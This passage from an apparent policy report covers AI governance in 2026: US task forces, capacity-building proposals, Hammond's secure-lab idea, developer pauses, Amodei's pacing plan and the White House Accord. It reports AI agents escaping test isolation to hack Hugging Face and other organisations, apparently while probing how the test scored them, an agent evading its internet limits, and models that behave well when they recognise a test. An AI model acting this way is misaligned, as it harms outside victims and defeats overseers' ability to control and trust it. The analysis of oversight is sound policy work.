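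The White House does not seem to have disclosed a budget or staff for Clayton's team, or any power for it to give companies orders. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the team is to recommend ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities", which suggests that it has no new powers.

The task force does not appear to have published any interim findings, but the White House has published an account of its first meeting, on 15 October. Members agreed to work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, and planned a way for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other problems. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

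### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. A memo dated 13 October says the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, prevent conflicts between offices, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance for prosecutors. Its targets include foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that use AI for fraud. It will also be the department's main contact with Clayton's force.

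The task force has asked prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI case, and again before they bring charges or settle. They don't appear to need its approval, but the National Law Review expects this to slow investigations somewhat and give companies' lawyers another chance to argue their case. The task force could help punish people who steal or misuse models, but it doesn't decide whether a model is safe to release.

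### How this compares with a crash programme

| Feature | A crash programme to build AGI | US government in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build AGI or superintelligence before a rival | Speed up science and help private companies stay ahead |
| Money | Perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Over $5 billion in agency commitments |
| Authority | Leaders who can direct the work and its funding | A science programme led by the Energy Department and shared among more than 15 agencies, and an advisory task force |
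| Secrecy | Secure sites and classified research | A largely public science programme, with classified AI tests and an unpublished review system |
| Control of companies | A merger, or a takeover of scarce chips | Voluntary reviews, and sometimes export controls |

A secret AGI project would not appear in any of these documents, but as Katzke and Futerman argue, its size would make it hard to hide.

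The US government comes closest to a crash programme in how its officials talk. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and its head, Cameron Stanley, said that the mission was "to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the office's programmes and contracts continue as before. But a Chinese analyst who takes "super intelligence" in its usual sense could read Stanley's words as a plan for a decisive strategic advantage. If Beijing responded with a crash programme of its own, the United States would have provoked a race without gaining any lead. Nothing here shows that Beijing has read the statement that way, but risking it for a change of name was unnecessary.

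### The argument over the light touch

The administration's main reason for regulating lightly is China. Trump says more rules would hold American companies back, and he has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The US-China Commission also reasoned from the rivalry with China, but it concluded that the state should fund a race. The administration prefers to leave the race to companies, a position that is easier to defend now that they can spend far more than Genesis does without public money.

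Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the way financial regulators manage risk. That comparison is an argument against a purely voluntary system, because banks and listed companies can't opt out of financial regulation. While Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and won over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Under Executive Order 14409, a company can decline a review, and the six technology companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord in September face no legal penalty if they ignore it.

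Democrats have made similar complaints about the Super Intelligence Force. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anyone or was a public-relations exercise. The February report will be a fair test of these criticisms, especially its position on whether companies must report serious incidents.

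### What the 2026 elections could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January 2027. They will then not need Republican support to hold hearings, issue subpoenas or refuse to fund programmes. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

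Passing laws will be harder. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), written the morning after the vote, said Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even then Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives (Akin, *A Political Shakeup*, 2026), so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

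Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a bill to make developers liable for some of the harm their systems cause. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda on "day 1", according to The Standard.

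According to National Law Review, many of these proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Hashim is more hopeful and, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), predicts that Congress will pass a law on frontier models in early 2027, which Trump might even sign. Cantwell's plan would replace the voluntary reviews with something much closer to the licensing that the June order avoided.

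Local votes may affect the race sooner. Voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or limits on data centres, and Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the country's planned expansion. If companies can't find anywhere to build, they will have more reason to ask for federal land and emergency powers, and the government will have more influence over how they use the computing power.

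## Building the capacity to act before choosing a course

Under President Trump's June order, American officials see a new model before its release only if the company offers it, and the order gives them no power to hold it back. Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should fix gaps like this before they settle on a larger strategy. They use "radical optionality" to mean avoiding restrictive rules for now while quickly acquiring the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well later.

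### Why prepare first

The case for building capacity before choosing a course rests on four assumptions. Transformative AI could arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight. And a government needs years to build the capacity to provide it.

They defend the third assumption by pointing to nuclear weapons, which even a committed libertarian wouldn't let private citizens buy. For the second, they cite Congress's 1992 law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. Detailed AI rules written today could become obsolete just as quickly, so they would rather have a government that can write good rules quickly.

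People who disagree about almost everything else could support building this capacity. Competent officials would help someone who wants strict licensing, and they would also help Aschenbrenner if the government started the project he predicts.

The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, because they consider a measure worth funding even if it has only a 5% chance of helping. This argument isn't useful for setting a budget because it supports every measure that might help. It also gives governments no way to decide which measures to take first, which they must do because officials' time and the attention of Congress are limited even when money isn't.

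### What they recommend

| Measure | What the government would gain | Cost to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency duties | Confidential test results and security details, and published safety policies | Very small |
| Audits | Independent checks on companies' safety plans | Somewhat higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Warnings from staff, even when nobody has broken a law | Some frivolous lawsuits |
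| Information sharing | Secure channels between agencies, allies and companies | Little |
| Flexible rules | Duties that begin only when a trigger occurs, and definitions an agency can update | Little before the trigger |
| Testing | More money and a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American testing body | Little |
| Security standards | Better protection against theft | Voluntary, but perhaps a condition of government contracts |
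| Hiring | Faster recruitment, and a "reserve corps" of outside experts for emergencies | None |
| No early ban on state AI laws | State rules that stay in force until Congress has a replacement | Possibly conflicting state rules |

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would make AI safer while barely hindering innovation. The claim is most convincing for reporting. The Biden administration proposed a rule that, by their account, would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

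The claim is weaker for rules with triggers. A company about to spend billions on a model has to consider that the model might trigger the rule, so the rule could affect its plans long before it applies.

### What a prepared government could do in a crisis

Suppose an engineer finds that a model her company uses only internally can break out of its test environment, and her managers keep using it anyway. As far as she knows, nobody has broken a law. California's general whistleblower law protects staff who report lawbreaking. The state's frontier AI law goes further, but only for employees whose jobs include assessing or managing catastrophic risks. If hers doesn't, the company might be able to fire her for telling officials.

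If federal law protected whistleblowers and required companies to report on their safety tests and security, she could take her warning to a designated agency. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would bar the company from retaliating against staff who disclose "substantial and specific" dangers. The agency would compare her account with the company's earlier reports. Government testers who knew the company's previous models could ask to examine this one, and officials could warn other developers to look for the same problem. Officials still couldn't order the company to stop, but they might learn of the danger within days instead of after an accident.

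An if-then rule could supply the missing power. Congress would pass a law now, with duties that begin only if a specified event occurs, so nobody would have to draft a new law during the crisis. In a hypothetical example, once a model can do most of its developer's AI research unaided, the developer must put the model's weights under the strictest security and get approval before training a successor. An agency would write the test for this ability and keep it up to date. When a model passed, the agency would notify the developer, and the duties would begin that day. The developer could challenge the finding in court.

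Without such a rule, officials would need Congress to pass a new law, and only 27 bills became law in 2023. Otherwise, they would have to stretch a power meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

Winter and Bullock want an agency to define the trigger because legislators can't revise a statute quickly. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed to pass another bill to change the threshold.

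### Hammond's Manhattan Project for safety

A more ambitious government could do safety work itself. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond proposed a joint venture between the state and the leading AI companies with five functions:

1. The heads of the companies would disclose their plans to the project in confidence and agree on common safety rules.
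2. The government would build highly secure data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet.
3. The project would compel the companies to work together on safety research, and to train and test risky models at secure sites.
4. Academics and other outsiders would be able to study the inner workings of large models.
5. Federal agencies would have a cloud platform for training their own models, which would protect sensitive data and make the state less dependent on powerful companies.

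Hammond proposes dividing AI work into three levels of risk, like the safety levels for biology laboratories. Companies could freely keep using and extending existing models. Anyone developing a slightly more powerful model would have to disclose the plan, accept tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centres.

He also wanted the government to train models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including some that might be dangerous, so that it would know years in advance what was coming. In 2023 this looked affordable. He estimated that GPT-4 had cost no more than $200 million to train, and thought several billion dollars would put the government well ahead. Companies now spend so much that a government spending a few billion would probably still be behind them.

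Hammond admits that such a project could jump straight to superintelligence, but he would rather find out under controlled conditions, where researchers might catch a hostile system as it acts. If controlling AI is as hard as the pessimists think, he argues, then either humanity is doomed anyway or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting everything down.

His reply assumes that the controls would hold, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. The reply also leaves out a third possibility, which is that people could learn to control superintelligence given another ten years, but the project would build it sooner. A foreign government would also have trouble telling this project from a crash programme, since both would train the world's most powerful models at secret sites. If China responded by racing, the project would have made safety harder to achieve.

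### What the UK institute does

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests and studies advanced models but does not compete to build them, so it is much less likely to alarm a rival. The institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power, and access to leading models before release. DSIT, the UK's science department, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software that others use to run their own tests.

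Bullock (2026) says the institute receives ten times as much money as its American counterpart, although Britain has a much smaller economy and AI industry. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for it (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Private AI companies can pay many times a government salary, so the institute's staff numbers are good evidence that a state can hire experts if it tries.

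The AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries and 60 grants from a £27 million fund. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language people can read. Another went to economists studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems aligned.

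The fund is small and has been irregular. It is worth roughly what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned to invest every half hour in 2026. The AI Security Institute had promised to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but by August it said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The institute performs parts of the first and fourth functions of Hammond's project. The main developers have signed access agreements with it, and it gives outside researchers money, computing power and software. But it can't compel anyone, and companies still train their models in their own data centres.

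The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop unsafe work. The committee wants a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training, block a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The government has already asked Parliament for narrower powers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that a new clause in a cybersecurity bill would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

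On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI might soon develop itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he drew on conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. He had the institute publish its briefing letter to him, and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. So the institute's experts can reach the prime minister quickly. But he could only offer to test the companies' models and ask the companies to be transparent.

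### What could be ready within a year

Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption is that capacity takes years to build. If they are right and transformative AI arrives in 2027, much of what they recommend would come too late. The times below are rough judgements, with a precedent where there is one.

| Measure | Likely time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve corps of experts | Months | The experts exist, but need contracts and security clearances |
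| Security standards in government contracts | Up to a year | Agencies have to write the standards, and companies have to meet them |
| More staff for an existing testing body | About a year | Money, pay rules and slow hiring |
| Whistleblower protection | About a year, if Congress acts | A bill already exists |
| Research grants | Seven months to award, then years for results | The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and made its awards in February 2026 |
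| If-then rules | One to several years | Congress has to agree, and an agency has to be able to test for the trigger |
| Mandatory audits | Several years | Auditors need standards, training and access |
| A new regulator | Several years | New law, new staff and court challenges |

The EU's experience supports the longer estimates. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will probably be difficult to amend. A government that thinks transformative AI could arrive in 2027 should therefore begin with the measures in the first few rows of the table, most of which build on people and agencies it already has. Britain could test new models in 2026 because it had started hiring years earlier.

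### Knowing when to stop preparing

Even with preparation, clear evidence may come too late. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the UK institute, despite its access, is still "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, but they don't say what evidence should persuade a government that this point has come, so companies that oppose regulation could always ask for more.

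If-then rules are the best reply, because legislators choose the trigger before a particular company has billions at stake. But they work only for dangers that a test can reliably detect.

Winter and Bullock also argue that their measures can pass while stronger ones can't. In April 2026 they said a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future. That November, American voters approved local bans and limits. Winter and Bullock probably had a national law in mind, but public opinion had clearly moved faster than they expected. This shift is a good reason to have options ready, including the stronger ones.

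### Who might misuse the powers

Others worry that regulators with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Bullock concedes that he can't promise they won't. He and Winter want elected politicians to supervise the agencies closely, and point out that most of the measures they propose let officials gather information but not issue orders.

They deliberately left out wider emergency powers, such as an expanded Defense Production Act. In their view, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the problem, because the government seems to have misused emergency powers to punish a company, yet people might want it to do the same things in a real emergency. As a further safeguard, they suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

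Without emergency powers, a well-prepared government might learn that a company was losing control of its AI and still have only old, ill-fitting laws with which to stop it. If-then rules can fill part of this gap with less danger than a general emergency power, since the law would list what officials may do and when. Even so, whoever controls the test could declare that a model had passed it, so courts would need the power to review the result quickly. The British MPs' plan would reduce this danger by having ministers decide which risks are acceptable, the institute supply the evidence, and the regulator enforce the limits.

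### Safety research that speeds up AI

Public funding for AI safety research can also make AI more capable. One Alignment Project grant pays Stanford physicists to study a training method whose results are easier to predict, which might help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. The physicists will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, any developer can use it, including those who take little care over safety.

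Supporters can reply that companies will seek faster training anyway, but have less reason to pay for research that won't improve their products. Hammond says, for example, that companies aren't racing to build models that give up some performance to be easier to understand. A public funder could also favour monitoring and containment over new training methods. It would need to make that choice independently of AI companies, but OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The fund is unlikely to speed up the industry much in any case, because it has so little money. Hammond's project could, because it would train the most powerful models in the world.

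## Developers' plans and the calls to pace development

Governments have few powers to stop a company from training a dangerous model, so for now companies mostly decide how fast the most capable AI advances. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked in his essay *What's the short timeline plan?* what these companies would do if AGI came within a few years. He complained about the lack of detailed public answers.

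### What developers had promised

Hobbhahn's minimum goals for a developer were to keep its model weights from being stolen and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. He wanted plans that would work without a scientific breakthrough, since there might be no time for one. His suggestions were mostly practical, such as keeping a model's written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it, and limiting the damage a disobedient model could do.

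Anthropic had made one of the clearest promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and the company pledged to pause if they weren't ready. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the leading models.

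This applies the logic of the race models to companies. It makes sense for a developer that is level with a reckless rival, but every company can claim to be in that position, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic later offered to slow down if all its rivals did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge.

Anthropic's broader plan is a "Race to the Top", which its chief executive explains in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits tell the companies they turned down that it was why they chose Anthropic, and those companies copy the practice to compete for staff. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects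 that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to be careful, and that it could set the same example from second place.

### The July intrusion and the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test scored them.

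Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April.

Both companies then paused some of their work. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses, and the Associated Press reported the one in September.

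| Company and month | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
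| Anthropic, November | The initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI's September pause followed another escape, in which an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

These pauses show that a developer can stop dangerous work within days, without waiting for a law. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and new product releases continued. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released one model on 22 September and two more on 9 November.

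### The call to pace the frontier

After the July intrusion, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter warning against AI systems building their own successors with no human involved. Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, gives the number in an opinion piece for Townhall (2026).

On 12 September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined them, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack suggested what more capable agents might do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned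 agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
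2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. But he expected research to continue at the same speed and suggested that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Holding back releases would do little about the danger that prompted the essay, since the model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

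Amodei hopes that slowing down will give researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. They would use the time to make models share human values more reliably, learn to interpret what happens inside them, test them for longer, and run their laboratories with fewer mistakes. Slowing down has little value if companies use the extra time for other things.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown of a year or two under his plan could use up the whole lead. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against the theft and copying of models, so that China slows down too. Mowshowitz thinks the danger is smaller than it looks, because Chinese companies are better at following the frontier than they would be at advancing it alone, so a slower American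 frontier would slow them too. If Mowshowitz is wrong, the plan depends on the third step, which Amodei considers the hardest.

### Six weeks, 14 days and a speed limit

On 30 November Amodei published the second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. The company wanted better security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with them by January. It was not responding to a particular incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

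Outsiders cannot easily check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October, before it sold shares to the public. Tech Trenches accepts that there probably was a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

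Anthropic has also promised that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

How much this rule would slow a company depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If the new model would make research 10% faster, researchers who have to use the old one for 14 days lose 1.4 days of progress, and those who wait 90 days lose nine. If it would double the speed of research, they lose 14 and 90 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI helps modestly, and a large effect if each model starts to dramatically speed up development of the next, which is when people would most need time to check what was happening.

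The exemption is a weak point, because much safety research also makes models more useful, and the company decides what counts as safety research. An evaluator with access to the company's research records could challenge doubtful cases, which makes the first of Amodei's steps important to the others. But according to Mowshowitz, companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets.

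The speed limit is one of five principles Amodei proposes for a federal law. The others are risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a rule that would block the training or release of models that were too capable for their safeguards. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that risk reports and audits would have much effect unless somebody could reject them. A company that wanted to cheat could satisfy the law with a report that gave regulators little information.

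### Objections to slowing down

Trump rejected the idea within days, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That argument holds only if winning is worth the risk. He has also called warnings about AI a hoax. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported are evidence against that claim, although breaking into a few companies is far from the catastrophe Amodei fears.

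Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He argued that a company becomes safer if it uses most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself, and Meta has pledged to do so, according to Townhall. Thayer builds on this by proposing that the president get frontier developers to commit 75% of their computing power to running models for customers and other practical purposes. He cites an estimate that they use less than 40% this way. He would direct part of that computing power to medicine, with the Genesis Mission aiming to cure cancer before Trump leaves office.

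Thayer's rule could bring large benefits sooner, and it would be easier to win voters' support for it than for a pause. But a fixed share does a poor job of limiting the pace of research when companies are growing fast. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for research. The rule would cut that to 25, but once the company had grown to 240 units, it could use 60 for research again under the same rule. Medical work can also make general models more capable, since a system that designs and interprets experiments in biology might be able to do the same in AI research.

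The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests a different motive. Testing, audits and licences cost money that Anthropic has and a new company may not, so rules could protect the leaders from competition, especially from companies that publish their models for anyone to use. This is a reasonable objection to heavy paperwork and a good reason to apply the rules only to the most capable models. It is less convincing against the speed limit, because a company that is behind gains less from using its own best model to build the next one. A waiting period would therefore probably hold back the leaders most.

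### Why companies cannot easily slow together

Altman, Amodei and Musk all endorsed pacing, but they haven't agreed to do it. The most obvious obstacle is competition. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that is three months ahead loses half its lead by waiting six weeks. It may also lose customers and researchers to rivals that keep going, and no company can be sure the others will keep their word.

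Investors add to the pressure, since people who provide billions of dollars usually expect the company to grow. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. xAI raised $20 billion to build infrastructure and develop AI faster, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

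Investors evidently didn't see Anthropic's six-week delay as a serious loss. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, although Tech Trenches notes that some investment funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a stock index. Investors might react very differently to a delay of a year.

The third obstacle is antitrust law, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. OpenAI and Anthropic can each decide alone to delay a model, but if they agreed to delay together, a customer could sue them for conspiring to withhold a better product. Companies that lose such a case can owe customers three times what the customers lost, and in serious cases executives can go to prison.

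A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow AI development. In 1978, engineers who had agreed not to bid against one another on price argued before the US Supreme Court that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. A pact to slow AI might be different enough to be upheld, particularly if it only set safety standards, but companies that joined one would be taking a considerable risk. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

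Safer options for companies include publishing safety research and lobbying Congress together for a law that makes all of them wait. Such a law would also remove the fear that a rival will cheat, at least within the United States. Another option is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. But the law exists mainly to increase production, so using it to slow an industry would invite a court challenge.

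The industry has apparently asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Thayer mentions a petition to let companies "operate safely", calls it dubious, and thinks the White House Accord should put an end to it. He doesn't say who filed it or what it would allow, and its status is unclear.

Andrew Ferguson, who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, also enforces antitrust law as chair of the Federal Trade Commission. His involvement may reassure companies that meet to discuss safety, but it can't fully protect them, since states and private customers can also bring antitrust cases.

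### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding".

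The accord begins with the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The table follows the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| Clause | What the companies agreed to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which tests to use, and which results are unacceptable |
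| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How independent the team is from the people building the models |
| External auditor or evaluator | Work with an outsider who assesses whether the controls work | What the outsider may see, and who hears the findings outside the company |
| Board committee | Appoint independent directors to receive the teams' and auditors' reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Whether the directors must stop a dangerous training run |
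| Shared standards | Meet to set standards and best practices | How strict the standards should be |
| Possible laws | Accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later | Which steps, and when |

The companies committed to these controls whether or not a law requires them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not agree on a single government-appointed auditor or testing method. The clauses also do not limit how fast anyone may improve a model. Amodei regards the accord as a step in the direction he proposed, and Thayer describes it as an agreement to embed evaluators in the laboratories. But a company could satisfy the auditor clause with an occasional inspection, which is much less than permanent access.

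The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' article of the same title (2026), which is a weaker commitment than the others.

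Companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for finishing the standards that the auditors will apply. An auditor hired early could help improve weak standards, but the company writes the standards and both chooses and pays the auditor. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to common standards, and regulators can punish them for a bad audit.

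### What the accord could detect, and what it cannot compel

The accord is best suited to failures like the one in July, when Hugging Face disclosed an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Good internal monitoring should let a developer notice such an attack in progress. The internal team and the auditor could then find out why the safeguards had failed, and the directors would hear about the failure from people other than the managers whose project caused it.

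It is much less likely to detect a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, since an auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests properly without knowing whether they reveal what the model would do elsewhere. It also wouldn't reliably show that AI research was speeding up beyond people's ability to supervise it. METR needed extended access to Anthropic's data and staff to measure the acceleration there, and the accord doesn't require anyone to grant such access.

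Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a company's agents have again been breaking into other people's computers, and the managers want to continue training. The auditor can tell the board committee, whose job is to see that the company fixes the problem. If the directors side with the managers, the accord gives nobody else the power to stop the training. It also doesn't require the company to warn the victims or the government, although other laws may, such as California's frontier AI law, which requires developers to report some serious incidents to the state.

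Regulators might have one indirect way to enforce the accord, since the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. But it would have to show that the company had misled its customers, and a promise of "robust" controls is so vague that a company could defend almost any system. The minimum standards due in January could make this easier if the companies publish them and write them precisely enough for outsiders to tell when a company has broken them.

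The companies could comply fully and still race. Each could monitor its models and pass its audits while training the next model as fast as its chips allowed. A developer that hadn't signed, whether in the United States or China, would have no obligations.

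## Deterring a rival's project by threat of sabotage

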